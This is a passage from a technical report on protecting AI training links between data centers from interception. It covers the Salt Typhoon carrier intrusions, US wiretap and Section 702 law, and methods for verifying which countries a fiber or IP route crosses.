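The agencies say the activity began by 2021. Investigators were still working on it in July 2025, so the campaign lasted at least four years. The intruders may have spent much less time in any one carrier. According to SC Media, T-Mobile's security team searched for suspicious activity for months in 2024 before finding the intruders. Its security chief and three colleagues then went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable. The company largely avoided a wider breach.

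#### What they got from the intercept systems

US law requires carriers to build systems for court-ordered wiretaps, and press reports from October 2024 onward said the intruders had reached some of those systems. Gizmodo reported that the hack exploited "security backdoors" and may have exposed the call audio and text messages of some victims.

The official account is narrower. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA stated that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and had copied certain information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. This confirms that they stole material connected with wiretaps, but not that they could start their own wiretaps, as the intruders in Greece did.

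A stolen list of wiretap targets would show China whom the US authorities were watching, but nothing about an AI developer's traffic. An intruder who controlled the intercept system, however, might be able to target the developer, at least on services where the carrier's equipment handles packets.

#### Whether they are gone

AT&T and Verizon announced in late December 2024 that they no longer detected the intruders in their networks, and Lumen made a similar statement soon after. US officials had warned earlier that month that they couldn't be certain the intruders were gone. In 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon for documents to support their claims and complained that the companies hadn't provided their outside security assessments.

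The carriers' statements could be sincere but wrong. The intruders deleted logs and kept several separate ways back in. The NSA and its partners also warn that the intruders sometimes read administrators' email to learn whether anyone had noticed them, and that removing only some of their access may prompt them to hide the rest. A carrier that sees no activity may have removed the intruders or may have stopped detecting them. Continued access isn't proven either, so a customer should choose protections that work in both cases.

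#### What came out in 2026

In August 2026, a US House committee published *Stranger Pings* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), a report on an investigation it had begun in response to Salt Typhoon. The committee found that three Chinese state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, had kept equipment and connections in US networks even though the regulator had revoked or refused to grant their US telecommunications licenses. The regulator's power to limit what the carriers sold didn't extend to removing equipment they had already installed.

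Constantin (2026), in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*, reports that the committee tied these footholds to the Salt Typhoon hack. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, gives the more modest detail that one of the companies' networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This alone doesn't show that the company took part, because packets cross many networks whose owners know nothing about their contents, but it is a good reason for link C's customer to check which networks its packets pass through. On an optical link, the companies' continued presence matters mainly if their racks are in the same buildings as the customer's connections.

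In November, EPIC, a US privacy organization, used a lawsuit to obtain a 2022 report that CISA had commissioned and then withheld. Gallagher quotes its warning that US networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world". The report concerns SS7 and Diameter, protocols that phone companies use to set up calls and exchange messages about subscribers. A training link doesn't depend on either. Two former officials also told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon didn't use SS7 to break into the US networks, though one said the group had used it for some early reconnaissance.

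#### The same access on a training link

The table assumes an intruder with the access to a carrier's routers and records that the advisory describes.

| Link | If the customer doesn't encrypt | If the customer encrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Dark fiber | No traffic; perhaps route maps and hut locations | The same |
| Carrier wavelength | No traffic from the routers; stolen diagrams and passwords could help in a second attack on the optical equipment | The same, and a successful second attack would yield only ciphertext |
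| IP transit | Copies of chosen packets, including passwords, code and checkpoints; the intruder could also divert or alter them | Ciphertext to record, the timing and size of packets, and a chance to attack the encryptors or interrupt the link |

The wavelength row depends on what investigators have seen so far. The intruders collected frames and packets, mostly from one manufacturer's routers, and the agencies expect them to target other types of equipment too. If a carrier's staff use the same accounts for routers and optical equipment, intruders who have broken into the routers may need little extra effort to get into the optical equipment. A customer buying a wavelength should ask the carrier whether its staff do this.

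Dark fiber doesn't protect the customer's own routers from the same group. The NSA and its partners warn that the intruders attack routers regardless of who owns them, and use the connections between carriers and customers to move from one network to another. An intruder in the site's router could copy data before it reaches the encryptor, whichever of the three links the site uses. Keeping that router's software current and its management logins off the Internet may therefore reduce the risk more than changing the type of link.

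### What the cases leave unknown

None of these cases involved model weights, gradients or checkpoints, so they don't show whether anyone has stolen model data from a carrier link. Li passed on information about people and companies, Fahd unlocked phones, and the intruders in Greece listened to calls. Salt Typhoon's known thefts were mostly of phone records, communications and data about the carriers' own networks.

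These cases are also a poor guide to how often such a theft would become public. AT&T had millions of dollars in missing payments to investigate, and Vodafone had undelivered text messages. Someone who copied the traffic on a training link might cause no fault and no bill. The customer couldn't see the copying from either end of the link, so the carrier would have to discover it and tell them.

Timing is another reason for caution. The investigations behind the joint advisory ended in July 2025, three months before Microsoft's Atlanta site began operating. Intruders looking for politicians' phone calls in 2024 had fewer training links to find than they would today, and may have been less interested in them.

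The evidence is strongest for IP transit, because Salt Typhoon copied customers' packets from carriers' routers, much as someone would copy packets from link C. For wavelengths, it shows that outsiders can get carrier passwords and network diagrams, but not that they have used them to copy a channel. It is weakest for dark fiber, because nobody in these cases tapped a strand, and the cases don't show how often a technician or subcontractor has taken a bribe to open a splice.

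## Working out who can be ordered to intercept in the United States

Vodafone's Greek switches contained wiretapping software because governments expect phone companies to be able to intercept calls. The United States has required this by law since 1994. The law covers only some of the links a laboratory can buy, so the choice of link affects whether the supplier has equipment ready to copy the traffic. A supplier outside that law can still be ordered to help with an interception, because other surveillance laws apply to almost anyone with access to the line.

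### Which companies must be able to intercept

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires telecommunications carriers to build their networks so that they can intercept communications when lawfully ordered to. The Act doesn't itself authorize any interception. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Interception of Digital and Other Communications*, a telecommunications carrier transmits or switches communications "as a common carrier for hire", which roughly means offering the service to the public on general terms. A company is exempt to the extent that it provides information services, such as storing or processing data.

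The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can also extend the law to a company whose service replaces a substantial part of local telephone service, if it finds that this is in the public interest. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), an FCC order, applies this power to any company that sells broadband Internet access over its own facilities. The FCC reasoned that broadband replaces the dial-up Internet access that phone lines provided in 1994, even for a customer who never makes a call. It also decided that "switching" includes what routers do.

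Universities and others challenged the order, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2006 by two votes to one. Under Judge Sentelle's opinion, broadband providers must make sure that officers can intercept what their networks carry. Judge Harry Edwards dissented, writing that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute", according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*. The majority deferred to the FCC's reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024 but left earlier decisions standing, so a buyer should assume that Internet providers are still covered.

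### What a covered carrier must build

Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a carrier must be able to separate one subscriber's communications from everyone else's and let the government intercept them as they pass. It must also be able to supply "call-identifying information", which shows where each communication comes from and goes to. It has to do all this unobtrusively, so a customer would notice an interception only if the carrier failed in that duty.

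The carrier must hand over the copy in a form that can be sent to another location, but the government has to arrange the line. Arranging one for link C is easy. Copying both directions of link A in full would take eight 400 Gb/s channels, costing about $48,000 a month at the lower wavelength price used for link A. An agency could afford that, but it would then have to store or filter everything that arrived.

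Agencies can't use CALEA to require a particular network design or to forbid a feature, so they can't use it to stop a carrier from selling strong encryption. A carrier has to decrypt a customer's traffic only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A carrier that sells an encrypted wavelength and keeps the keys must therefore deliver readable data wherever CALEA applies.

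If the carrier supplies the encryption device but only the customer has the keys, CALEA doesn't require the carrier to decrypt. It also doesn't clearly require the carrier to change the device's software to get the keys, but an order under another law could require the carrier to provide technical help.

### The exemption for private networks

CALEA's capability duties don't apply to equipment or services that carry traffic for private networks, or that only connect one carrier to another. A link between two of a laboratory's own sites looks like a private network in the ordinary sense, but the Act doesn't define the term.

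According to a note by the law firm K&L Gates, the court made clear in its 2006 decision that CALEA doesn't extend to private networks, but it declined to decide whether the law covers equipment that joins a private network to a public one. The firm expected the court to resist if the FCC later tried to regulate a private operator's own gateway routers. The American Council on Education, which brought the case, understood the exemption to include the networks of many research institutions and corporations.

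Computerwoche's *US gov't wiretapping laws and your network* treats a network with no possible path to the Internet as clearly private, and other networks as less certain cases. Few training networks are that isolated, because datasets come in from outside and staff log in remotely. The law is probably best read as placing the interception duty on the company selling the Internet connection, at that connection, and exempting the private link behind it. A laboratory that wants more certainty can keep the training link on separate equipment with no route to the Internet.

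The table below applies these rules to each way of buying a link. Only the rows for owned fiber and Internet access are fairly settled.

| Option | Must the supplier be able to intercept this link? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own cable, own equipment | No | The laboratory carries its own traffic and isn't "for hire" |
| IRU or dark fiber lease | Probably not | The supplier provides strands but doesn't transmit or switch anything on them |
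| Wavelength or managed network between the laboratory's sites | Probably not | It carries traffic for a private network, often under an individually negotiated contract |
| Carrier Ethernet or private routed network | Probably not, unless it includes Internet access | The same exemption, though the carrier's switches and routers may have intercept functions for other customers |
| IP transit, provider at each US end | Yes, in most cases | The FCC's broadband order |
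| IP transit, networks in between | Usually not for this customer | The laboratory isn't their subscriber, and connections between carriers are exempt |

A laboratory that owns fiber could lose its place in the first row by selling spare capacity to the public, because it might then become a carrier.

### Orders to companies that CALEA doesn't cover

Interception orders come from other laws. In criminal cases, the Wiretap Act lets a judge authorize an interception after finding probable cause that someone is committing a serious crime and that the interception will pick up communications about it. In intelligence cases, Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the line to be tapped. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides those applications in secret.

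Under either law, the judge can direct a carrier, a landlord, a custodian or another person to give the technical help needed for an interception and to keep the interception secret. Neither law limits these orders to companies that CALEA covers. The owner of an amplifier hut could therefore be ordered to let agents in, even though it never had to build an intercept system. An exempt supplier has nothing prepared, so the interception would take longer, cost more and probably involve more people.

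A "pen register" order is weaker and covers only addressing information. In a criminal case, a government lawyer must certify that the information is relevant to an investigation but doesn't have to show probable cause. The government could use such an order on link C to learn that two encryptors are exchanging traffic and roughly when.

### Section 702 directives

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, does not require a court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the procedures for collecting the communications of foreigners abroad. The court reviews the procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The government then sends directives to "electronic communication service providers", which must help collect the communications of the targets it has chosen.

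Section 702 surveillance is much larger in scale than surveillance under Title I. Michigan Public (2026) reported that intelligence agencies use Section 702 each year to collect the electronic communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners. A provider can challenge a directive before the court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce one.

#### Who counts as a provider since 2024

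The original definition covered phone carriers, email and cloud companies, and other communication services with access to their customers' communications. A data center landlord that supplied only space, power and cooling had a good argument that it was none of these. In 2024, Congress extended the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities, but not commercial landlords.

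CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) says data centers were reportedly the real target of the change, though the government never confirmed this. The Biden administration promised to use the new wording only for the undisclosed kind of business that had prompted it. The Trump administration has made no such promise, and Senator Mark Warner's proposed clarification never became law. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told CyberScoop there was no reliable information on whether the feared expansion had happened.

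On a training link, the new wording could apply to companies that sell no communications service at all:

- the landlord of a building where the laboratory's cable meets the carrier's;
- the owner of an amplifier hut, or a contractor with keys to it;
- a company that runs the laboratory's network operations center.

A fiber owner that only leases out strands may also fit the definition, if strands and connection panels count as equipment, but no published decision settles this. Many fiber owners are phone carriers, which the old definition already covered. The laboratory is also likely to be a provider if it offers a chatbot or rents out computing.

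#### The lapse in June 2026

A sunset clause repealed Title VII of FISA, including Section 702, on June 12, 2026. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that orders, authorizations and directives already issued remain in effect until they expire. The court reportedly approved the program for another year in March, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives March 17, 2027 as the date when collection must stop. A company that received a directive before the repeal therefore still has to comply. It is less clear whether the government can send a directive to a company that had none.

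Some lawmakers doubted that companies would keep cooperating. Warner said that carriers and technology companies had told Congress in 2024 that the court's approval wouldn't be enough without the statute's legal protection. Representative Jim Himes noted that nobody had tested the government's theory in court, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The other side has the stronger argument. The Brennan Center points out that companies can't choose whether to comply, and that Yahoo refused during a similar gap in 2008 and lost. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the intelligence court enforced a directive in that case even though the law behind it had expired. It also finds that the current transition rules expressly keep the liability protection for existing directives. That answers Wiley Rein's concern in *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*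 (2026) that companies responding to FISA directives lack immunity.

In late November, Congress was still arguing about renewing Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress takes over in January. Himes wants to act before then because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want major reforms first, including a warrant requirement. One bill, S. 3893, would add that requirement and narrow the definition of a provider. The narrower definition matters more to a landlord or hut owner than the warrant requirement does.

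If Congress does nothing, the wide definition disappears along with the directives, and the government will generally need a Title I order for each target. The Congressional Research Service also says two senators asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Landlords and custodians could still receive Title I orders, so the main change would be how much the government has to prove. Counsel should check the legal position again before signing a contract that runs past March 2027.

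### Whether carriers must secure their networks

CALEA also has a security rule, section 105, which requires a carrier to ensure that any interception within its switching premises can start only with lawful authorization and the active involvement of one of its employees. Since Salt Typhoon, the FCC has taken two opposite positions on how much this rule covers.

In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. The duty covered how carriers manage their networks as well as which equipment they buy. The FCC thought a carrier was unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring more than a password to log in. It also proposed that communications companies certify every year that they had a plan for managing cybersecurity risks.

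The industry's trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider. In November 2025, under its new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted two to one to cancel the ruling and withdraw the proposal. The majority concluded that the FCC had misread the law and imposed a vague duty that wouldn't stop capable attackers. It preferred to work with the carriers, which had agreed to fix vulnerable equipment faster, review who has access, search for intruders and share more information. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that voluntary promises are no substitute for an enforceable duty and that the FCC was removing its one meaningful response to the hack without replacing it.

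Section 105 supports part of each position. An intruder who can start an interception on a carrier's router has done what the section requires the carrier to prevent, and weak passwords make that easier. A duty to protect billing records or office computers is much harder to find in the text. The FCC could have kept a narrower ruling that covered only equipment able to copy customers' traffic, which would have addressed most of what concerns a laboratory.

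The older rules on interceptions still apply. In 2006 the FCC gave Internet providers 90 days to comply with its system security requirements. Under these, a carrier must appoint someone responsible for interceptions and keep a record of each one, which Vodafone did not do. But the rules mainly cover procedure, so a carrier can follow them and still have a badly protected router where an intruder can bypass the procedure and copy traffic.

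After the reversal, a buyer can't count on a general federal duty to protect the equipment its traffic crosses. The January ruling would have done little for dark fiber anyway, because the supplier has no switching equipment on the customer's strands.

### Where an order goes when the laboratory owns the fiber

If the laboratory owns the fiber, there is no carrier with a duty to be ready to intercept its traffic. An agency could still serve an order on the laboratory itself. At least a few people there would then know about the order and could have a lawyer challenge it, but they would usually have to keep it secret, perhaps even from most of their colleagues.

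But the agency chooses whom to serve with the order. If the laboratory owns the cable, the agency could serve the landlord at one end or a contractor with access to the huts, and the laboratory might never find out. After a criminal wiretap ends, the court normally requires that the people named in the order be notified, but the owner of the line may not be one of them. FISA surveillance usually stays secret unless the government uses the results in a legal case.

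Encryption is a more reliable way to have the order served on the laboratory, whichever type of link it uses. If only the laboratory has the keys, an agency that wants readable data has to come to the laboratory or break into its systems. A laboratory that wants to know about orders should therefore pay for encryptors and key management first. It should also decide which staff may respond to an order, so that an engineer at a remote site doesn't have to decide alone how to respond.

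Link C is the exception, because an agency could serve an order on the company that owns the machines where the data is decrypted. That company was probably a provider even under the pre-2024 definition, and it might have to comply without telling its tenant.

### Whether training traffic is a lawful target

Gradients count as communications under US wiretap law, which defines an electronic communication as a transfer of almost any kind of data over a wire or similar system. The definition doesn't require a person to be speaking or writing at either end, and CALEA uses the same one.

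Even so, an agency would rarely have grounds for an order. For a criminal wiretap, it would have to show that the link carries communications about a crime, and synchronization traffic between two campuses contains none. Section 702 fits link A even less well, because it doesn't allow the government to target an American company, or to deliberately collect communications when it knows that the sender and all the recipients are in the United States.

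An agency with a lawful reason to want the weights could get a search warrant for the servers, which store complete copies. Interception would be slower and might yield only ciphertext.

Some cases are more plausible:

- An employee may be using the link to steal the model. The laboratory would probably help the investigators, and because its own machines are at both ends, it may be able to consent to monitoring.
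- A foreign company may be training on a rented cluster in the United States. According to Wiley Rein, the court currently permits collection under Section 702 on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and the drug trade. An ordinary commercial run would fit none of these, but a run for a foreign ministry might.
- The link may also carry conversations between a chatbot and users abroad, some of whom could be intelligence targets. A laboratory can avoid having an order for those conversations sweep up gradients by keeping user traffic on a separate link, or at least under separate keys.

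For most laboratories, misuse of the carrier's interception system is therefore a bigger concern than a lawful order. That risk depends on the type of link. On owned or leased dark fiber, no supplier has such a system connected to the signal. A carrier providing a wavelength between private sites probably doesn't need one, though it can still duplicate the signal. On IP transit, the provider at each US end usually must have one.

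CALEA adds less to the risk on IP transit than this suggests, because most carrier routers can mirror traffic whether or not the law requires it. The Act does add a ready-made system for copying one customer's traffic unobtrusively, so an intruder who took control of it would have less to build than the intruders in Greece did.

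## Finding out which countries a route passes through

If a link leaves the United States, as some links between American cities do, other governments may be able to order an interception too. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that the physical route determines which countries' laws apply to data in transit, even when all the computing and storage stay in the home country. The customer therefore has to find out which countries the route crosses before asking what their laws permit.

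### Domestic links that cross a border

The customer specifies the two ends of a link, and the carrier chooses the cables between them. The cheapest path, or the only one with spare capacity, may run through a neighboring country.

Zayo's direct cable between New York and Chicago stays in the United States. For customers who want a separate second path, Zayo's *New York to Chicago Route Overview* lists a southern route through Columbus, Ohio, and a northern one through Toronto. The map in a newer Zayo sheet, *Spread Ultra Low Latency Route*, also shows Windsor and Hamilton, Ontario.

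A customer might use the direct cable as its working path, which normally carries the traffic, and the Toronto route as its protection path, which takes over after a fault. The traffic would then cross Canada only during faults, perhaps for a few hours a year, so a test on an ordinary day wouldn't reveal the Canadian route.

Overland traffic between Alaska and the other mainland states has to cross Canada. MTA, an Alaskan telephone cooperative, built the AlCan ONE cable, which runs nearly 300 miles from the town of North Pole to the Canadian border. Canadian carriers take the traffic south from there, according to MTA's chief executive in Alaska Public Media's *Palmer telecom begins work on first overland fiber optic link* (2019). MTA (2022) later announced an extension to Calgary and Chicago. According to Lightwave's *MTA Fiber Holdings announces plans for AlCan ONE Alaskan terrestrial fiber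 network*, the network was to carry only traffic that starts and ends in the United States. MTA didn't identify the Canadian carriers, so a customer would have to ask for their names.

Canadian traffic also detours through the United States. CIRA, which runs Canada's .ca Internet addresses, describes an older study in which traffic between Canadian destinations spent 27% of its time in the United States. One reason was that carriers had upgraded cross-border routes faster than domestic ones, so the path with the most capacity between two Canadian cities might run through New York or Seattle. OpenMedia uses a different measure, the share of domestic traffic that passes through the United States, and puts it at over 25% on its campaign page *Canadian Digital Sovereignty, NOW!*

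The Canadian government wants a national network under its own control. CircleID's *Canada Plans Sovereign Broadband Backbone With New Fibre Investment Incentive* reported in September 2026 that the government hadn't disclosed the route, the owner or the timetable. Legree (2026), in *Budget 2026*, found almost no further detail in November.

The seller's name doesn't reveal the route either. A carrier with no cable on part of a route may use a competitor's cable there in exchange for letting the competitor use its cable elsewhere. Carriers also buy capacity from each other. For example, Deutsche Telekom Global Carrier, the German company's wholesale division, chose United Fiber & Data to supply wavelengths between New Jersey and Virginia. Zayo claims to be one of only three companies that own fiber between New York and Chicago. If so, every other seller on that route depends on one of the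 three. Lightpath claims that most carriers sell routes they lease from someone else. Lightpath has an interest in saying this because it advertises routes it owns, but the other examples make the claim plausible.

### Getting the route from documents

The customer should ask the carrier for a file that maps the route of the customer's circuit, usually a KMZ file, which ordinary mapping software can open. A general network map isn't enough, because it shows where the carrier has cable but not which cable the circuit will use. The customer needs one file for the working path and one for each protection path. Each file should mark the huts, switching nodes and regeneration points, and name the owner of every section.

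Some carriers restore service automatically over whatever capacity is free, so there may be no fixed protection path to map. In that case, the customer should ask which countries the carrier can exclude from automatic rerouting. A carrier that won't give exact locations before a contract is signed can still list the countries and border crossings, then supply the full files later under a confidentiality agreement.

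The next step is to compare the files with records that the carrier didn't prepare for this customer, such as public cable maps and landing licenses, which show where underwater cables come ashore. Routes far from the sea can also use underwater cables. Converge Digest's *Crosslake Fibre activates Toronto* describes a 58 km cable under Lake Ontario that links Toronto to New York State.

On land, lists of amplifier sites can help show which countries a route passes through. Zayo publishes the addresses of 13 sites on its direct New York to Chicago cable, all in Illinois, Indiana, Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The sites are about 110 km apart on average, so the cable is unlikely to detour into Canada between them.

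Old fault reports can be even better evidence, because repair crews need a real location. In April 2024, Canada's research network, CANARIE, lost a 100 Gb/s circuit between Toronto and New York. It first reported the fault as between Toronto and Buffalo and, two minutes later, as in Hamilton (CANARIE, 2024). Hamilton is at the western end of Lake Ontario, so the circuit evidently went around the lake by land, not through a cable under it. A customer can ask for a route's past fault reports before signing.

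### Testing the route with delay

Documents can be wrong or out of date, so the customer should also measure how long a signal takes to reach the far site and return. Light travels about 204,000 km a second in ordinary fiber, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most about 102 km of fiber between the sites. The real path is shorter than this limit if the signal also spends time in equipment.

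Link A's sites are 1,100 km apart, so a round trip needs at least 1,100 ÷ 102 = 10.8 milliseconds. Suppose the customer measures 13.0 milliseconds. The path can then be at most 13.0 × 102 = 1,326 km long. If it passes through some town, the distance from the first site to the town plus the distance from the town to the second site can't exceed 1,326 km. All the places that meet this condition form an ellipse with the two sites as its foci. The ellipse is widest halfway between the sites, where it reaches this far to either side of the straight line:

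√(663² − 550²) ≈ 370 km

Here 663 km is half the longest possible path and 550 km is half the distance between the sites. The ellipse also extends 113 km beyond each site.

| Round-trip time on link A | Longest possible path | Farthest reach to either side |
|---|---|---|
| 11.0 ms | 1,122 km | 111 km |
| 12.0 ms | 1,224 km | 268 km |
| 13.0 ms | 1,326 km | 370 km |
| 15.0 ms | 1,530 km | 532 km |

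The ellipse widens quickly at first, so a route could cross a border 100 km away even if the reading is only 0.2 milliseconds above the minimum. NVIDIA measured 21 milliseconds between sites about 1,000 km apart, which would allow a path to run almost 950 km to either side of the direct line.

#### What a short delay proves

A reading of 13.0 milliseconds rules out a distant detour, because a path through a place 500 km to the side of the line would be at least 1,487 km long and take at least 14.6 milliseconds. But the reading can't show whether the path crossed a border that runs through the ellipse.

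Zayo's direct cable, for example, is 827 miles (1,331 km) long and has a round-trip time of 12.99 milliseconds. A route running straight from Chicago to Toronto and then straight to New York would be only about 1,250 km long, and light in fiber could make the round trip in just over 12 milliseconds. The delay alone therefore can't rule out a route through Toronto. The list of amplifier sites is much better evidence.

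The same figures work out at 102.5 km per millisecond, slightly above the limit, probably because of rounding or end points that don't quite match. A customer whose ellipse ends close to a border should therefore allow a margin of a percent or two. The customer should also ask whether any section uses hollow-core fiber, in which light travels through air almost 1.5 times as fast as in ordinary fiber. If the whole route used it, 13.0 milliseconds would allow a route of about 1,950 km.

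A short delay also doesn't prove that nobody copied the light. A splitter can copy it without slowing the original signal, so the measured delay is the same wherever the copy goes.

The test does little to identify the countries on link B. If the Norwegian site is 2,100 km from London and the path is 3,000 km long, a round trip takes at least 29.4 milliseconds. The ellipse then extends about 1,070 km to either side of the straight line between them and includes Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and northern France.

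Delay is better used to check a particular map. If the file for link A shows 1,290 km of cable, a round trip should take at least 12.6 milliseconds. Assuming ordinary fiber, a reading of 12.0 milliseconds would prove that the traffic took a shorter path than the one in the file. A reading of 15.0 milliseconds would leave up to 240 km unexplained. Spare cable coiled in manholes and equipment delays might account for some of that, but the customer should ask about the rest.

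On dark fiber, the customer can also measure the length of each section between huts by sending light pulses down the fiber, as technicians do for inspections. If a link has a protection path, the customer should ask the carrier to switch to it during the first tests and measure that path too. The carrier may move the circuit later, so the customer will need to repeat the measurements while the link is in service.

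#### When the wrong device answers

The calculation assumes that the replying device is at the far site. If it is closer, the measured time is too short and the ellipse too small. Suppose link A really took a 2,000 km path through another country, so that a reply from the far site would take at least 19.6 milliseconds. A device 1,326 km along that path could reply after 13.0 milliseconds, and the customer would wrongly rule out the detour.

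This can happen innocently, because the carrier's test equipment may be in its own building some distance from the customer's site. Some Internet services also use one address for many locations and answer from the nearest one.

A dishonest device can also appear closer than it is by replying before the test message arrives, and it can always appear farther away by waiting. In *Alibi Routing*, Levin, Lee and colleagues (2015) prevent early replies by putting an unpredictable number in each test message and requiring the reply to contain it. The customer should do the same, and have its own encryptor or server at the far site sign the reply with a secret key. The test then fails only if someone has stolen the key or moved the device.

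### Detours on routed networks

Link C's customer can't get a map of the whole route, because its packets cross networks with which it has no contract. It can run traceroute, a program that tries to list the addresses of the routers along a path, and look up the country of each address. But traceroute doesn't show where the cables between routers run. If a router in Chicago is followed by one in New York, the output is the same whether the cable between them runs through Ohio or Ontario.

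In *Characterizing and Avoiding Routing Detours Through Surveillance States*, Edmundson, Ensafi and colleagues (2016) ran traceroutes from RIPE Atlas probes in Brazil, India, Kenya, the Netherlands and the United States. These probes are small measurement devices that volunteers connect to their networks. The researchers traced paths from each country to its 100 most popular websites and to other sites that supplied content for those pages.

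One study found that 84% of the Brazilian paths it examined entered the United States, even though Brazil had built exchange points where its networks could connect directly. But 77% of the Brazilian paths ended at servers in the United States, so most of the paths that entered the country weren't detours.

The figures for traffic that left a country and came back are more relevant to link C. In the Netherlands, 62% of domestic paths went abroad, despite the large exchange point in Amsterdam. For the United States, 11.2% of paths left the country and returned. 8.1% of the American paths passed through Canada, although none ended there.

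Edmundson and colleagues ignored routers they couldn't locate, so they treat their results as minimum figures. This is right for missing routers, but a wrong location can either add a country or hide one. For example, their database sometimes placed Portuguese routers in Spain. The percentages are also a poor guide to link C today, because they describe visits to popular websites in January 2016.

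#### Testing both directions

Edmundson and colleagues also tested how often packets return through different countries, using 100 probes and eight Amazon servers. The two directions crossed the same countries only about 30% of the time, and 45% of the time the return path crossed at least one country that the outward path didn't. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025) analyzed almost 28 million traceroutes from one day in February 2024. Judging by the number of routers, at most 21% followed the same path both ways. Link C's customer should therefore run traceroute from both ends.

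The delay test is also weaker when traffic returns by a different path, because a round-trip time limits only the combined length of the two paths. For sites 1,100 km apart, a round-trip time of 13.0 milliseconds means the paths total at most 2,652 km. If one were as short as possible, the other could be 1,552 km long and run almost 550 km from the straight line between the sites.

*Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* also has the most recent country figures, which cover traffic between Central Asian countries and Iran. Russia was on the path in 42.4% of traceroutes from Kazakhstan, 72.6% from Tajikistan and 80.7% from Iran. Azerbaijan came second, appearing in 46.9% of traceroutes from Iran. The analysis appears to assign each network to the country where it is registered, but some of the network's routers may be elsewhere. Even so, if a customer rents a cluster in a region with few direct links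 between neighboring countries, its packets will probably cross a third country.

#### Using relays to avoid a country

Sending traffic through a relay, a server elsewhere that forwards it, can sometimes keep it out of a particular country. With 12 relays to choose from, Edmundson and colleagues reduced the share of Brazilian paths crossing the United States from 84% to 37%. Relays also cut the share of American paths that left the country and returned from 11.2% to 1.3%. They helped much less in Kenya, because paths from Kenya to all but one of the relays crossed the United States.

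A relay doesn't prove that the packets stayed out of the country, since they may cross it on the way to the relay or after leaving it. Levin and colleagues solve this by combining a relay with a delay limit. The relay signs each packet to prove that it passed through. The sender then checks that the packet traveled too fast to have visited the forbidden country as well. For the part of the path between the sender s and the relay r, the condition is

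(1 + δ) × R(s, r) < the smallest possible R(s, f) + R(f, r)

where R is a round-trip time, f is any point in the forbidden country and δ is a safety margin. A similar condition applies between the relay and the destination. If both hold, the packet and its reply avoided the country.

Levin and colleagues calculate the right-hand side from distances, assuming that signals travel at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. That is 2% slower than light travels in ordinary fiber, so the margin shouldn't be zero.

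A simulation of 20,000 computers around the world used a margin that required any detour to take more than twice as long as the measured path. For about 10% of pairs, the method couldn't prove that traffic had avoided China, and for 22% it couldn't prove that traffic had avoided the United States. The method works badly when either end is close to the forbidden country. For example, if a user in Italy contacts a server in Norway and wants to avoid Germany, the relay would have to be somewhere between the Middle East and India, even with a margin of only 20%.

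Even a valid proof doesn't rule out eavesdropping, because a router on the approved path can send a copy of the traffic to the forbidden country. *What's (Not) Validating Network Paths* (2018), a survey of such methods, therefore describes this one as better suited to preventing tampering than eavesdropping.

Applying the method to all of link C's traffic would require a check on every packet and a relay that could handle 20 Gb/s. Levin and colleagues suggest using it only for the key exchange, to prove that nobody in the forbidden country inserted themselves between the two ends. The encrypted data could then take any route. But link C's customer would gain little from this if its encryptors already authenticate each other.

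## Judging a route that crosses a border

Once the customer knows which countries a route crosses, it has to find out who would receive an order under each country's law, who has to authorize it, whether the customer would hear of it, and whether the law covers a company that only owns fiber. Link B starts in Norway, crosses Sweden and ends in London, and all three countries allow an intelligence agency to copy cross-border traffic in bulk.

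### Link B, country by country

#### Sweden

Under Sweden's Electronic Communications Act (*Lag om elektronisk kommunikation*, Svensk författningssamling, 2022), every operator that owns a cable carrying signals across the border has a standing duty to transfer those signals to "interaction points", without waiting for an order. It must report these points to a government agency. Operators that use someone else's cable must also hand over any information that makes the signals easier to handle, which could include a list of which wavelength belongs to which customer. They must all keep this secret, so link B's carrier can't warn its customer.

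The FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence service, is the agency that wants the signals. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the European Court of Human Rights describes a system in which all cable traffic that crosses the border goes to collection points, which store nothing, and only a limited amount goes further. According to the Global Network Initiative (2017), describing an earlier version of the same duty, a separate inspectorate controls the connection and passes some of the signals to the FRA. Link B at full load carries about 4,300 TB a day in each direction, so the FRA would have to be selective.

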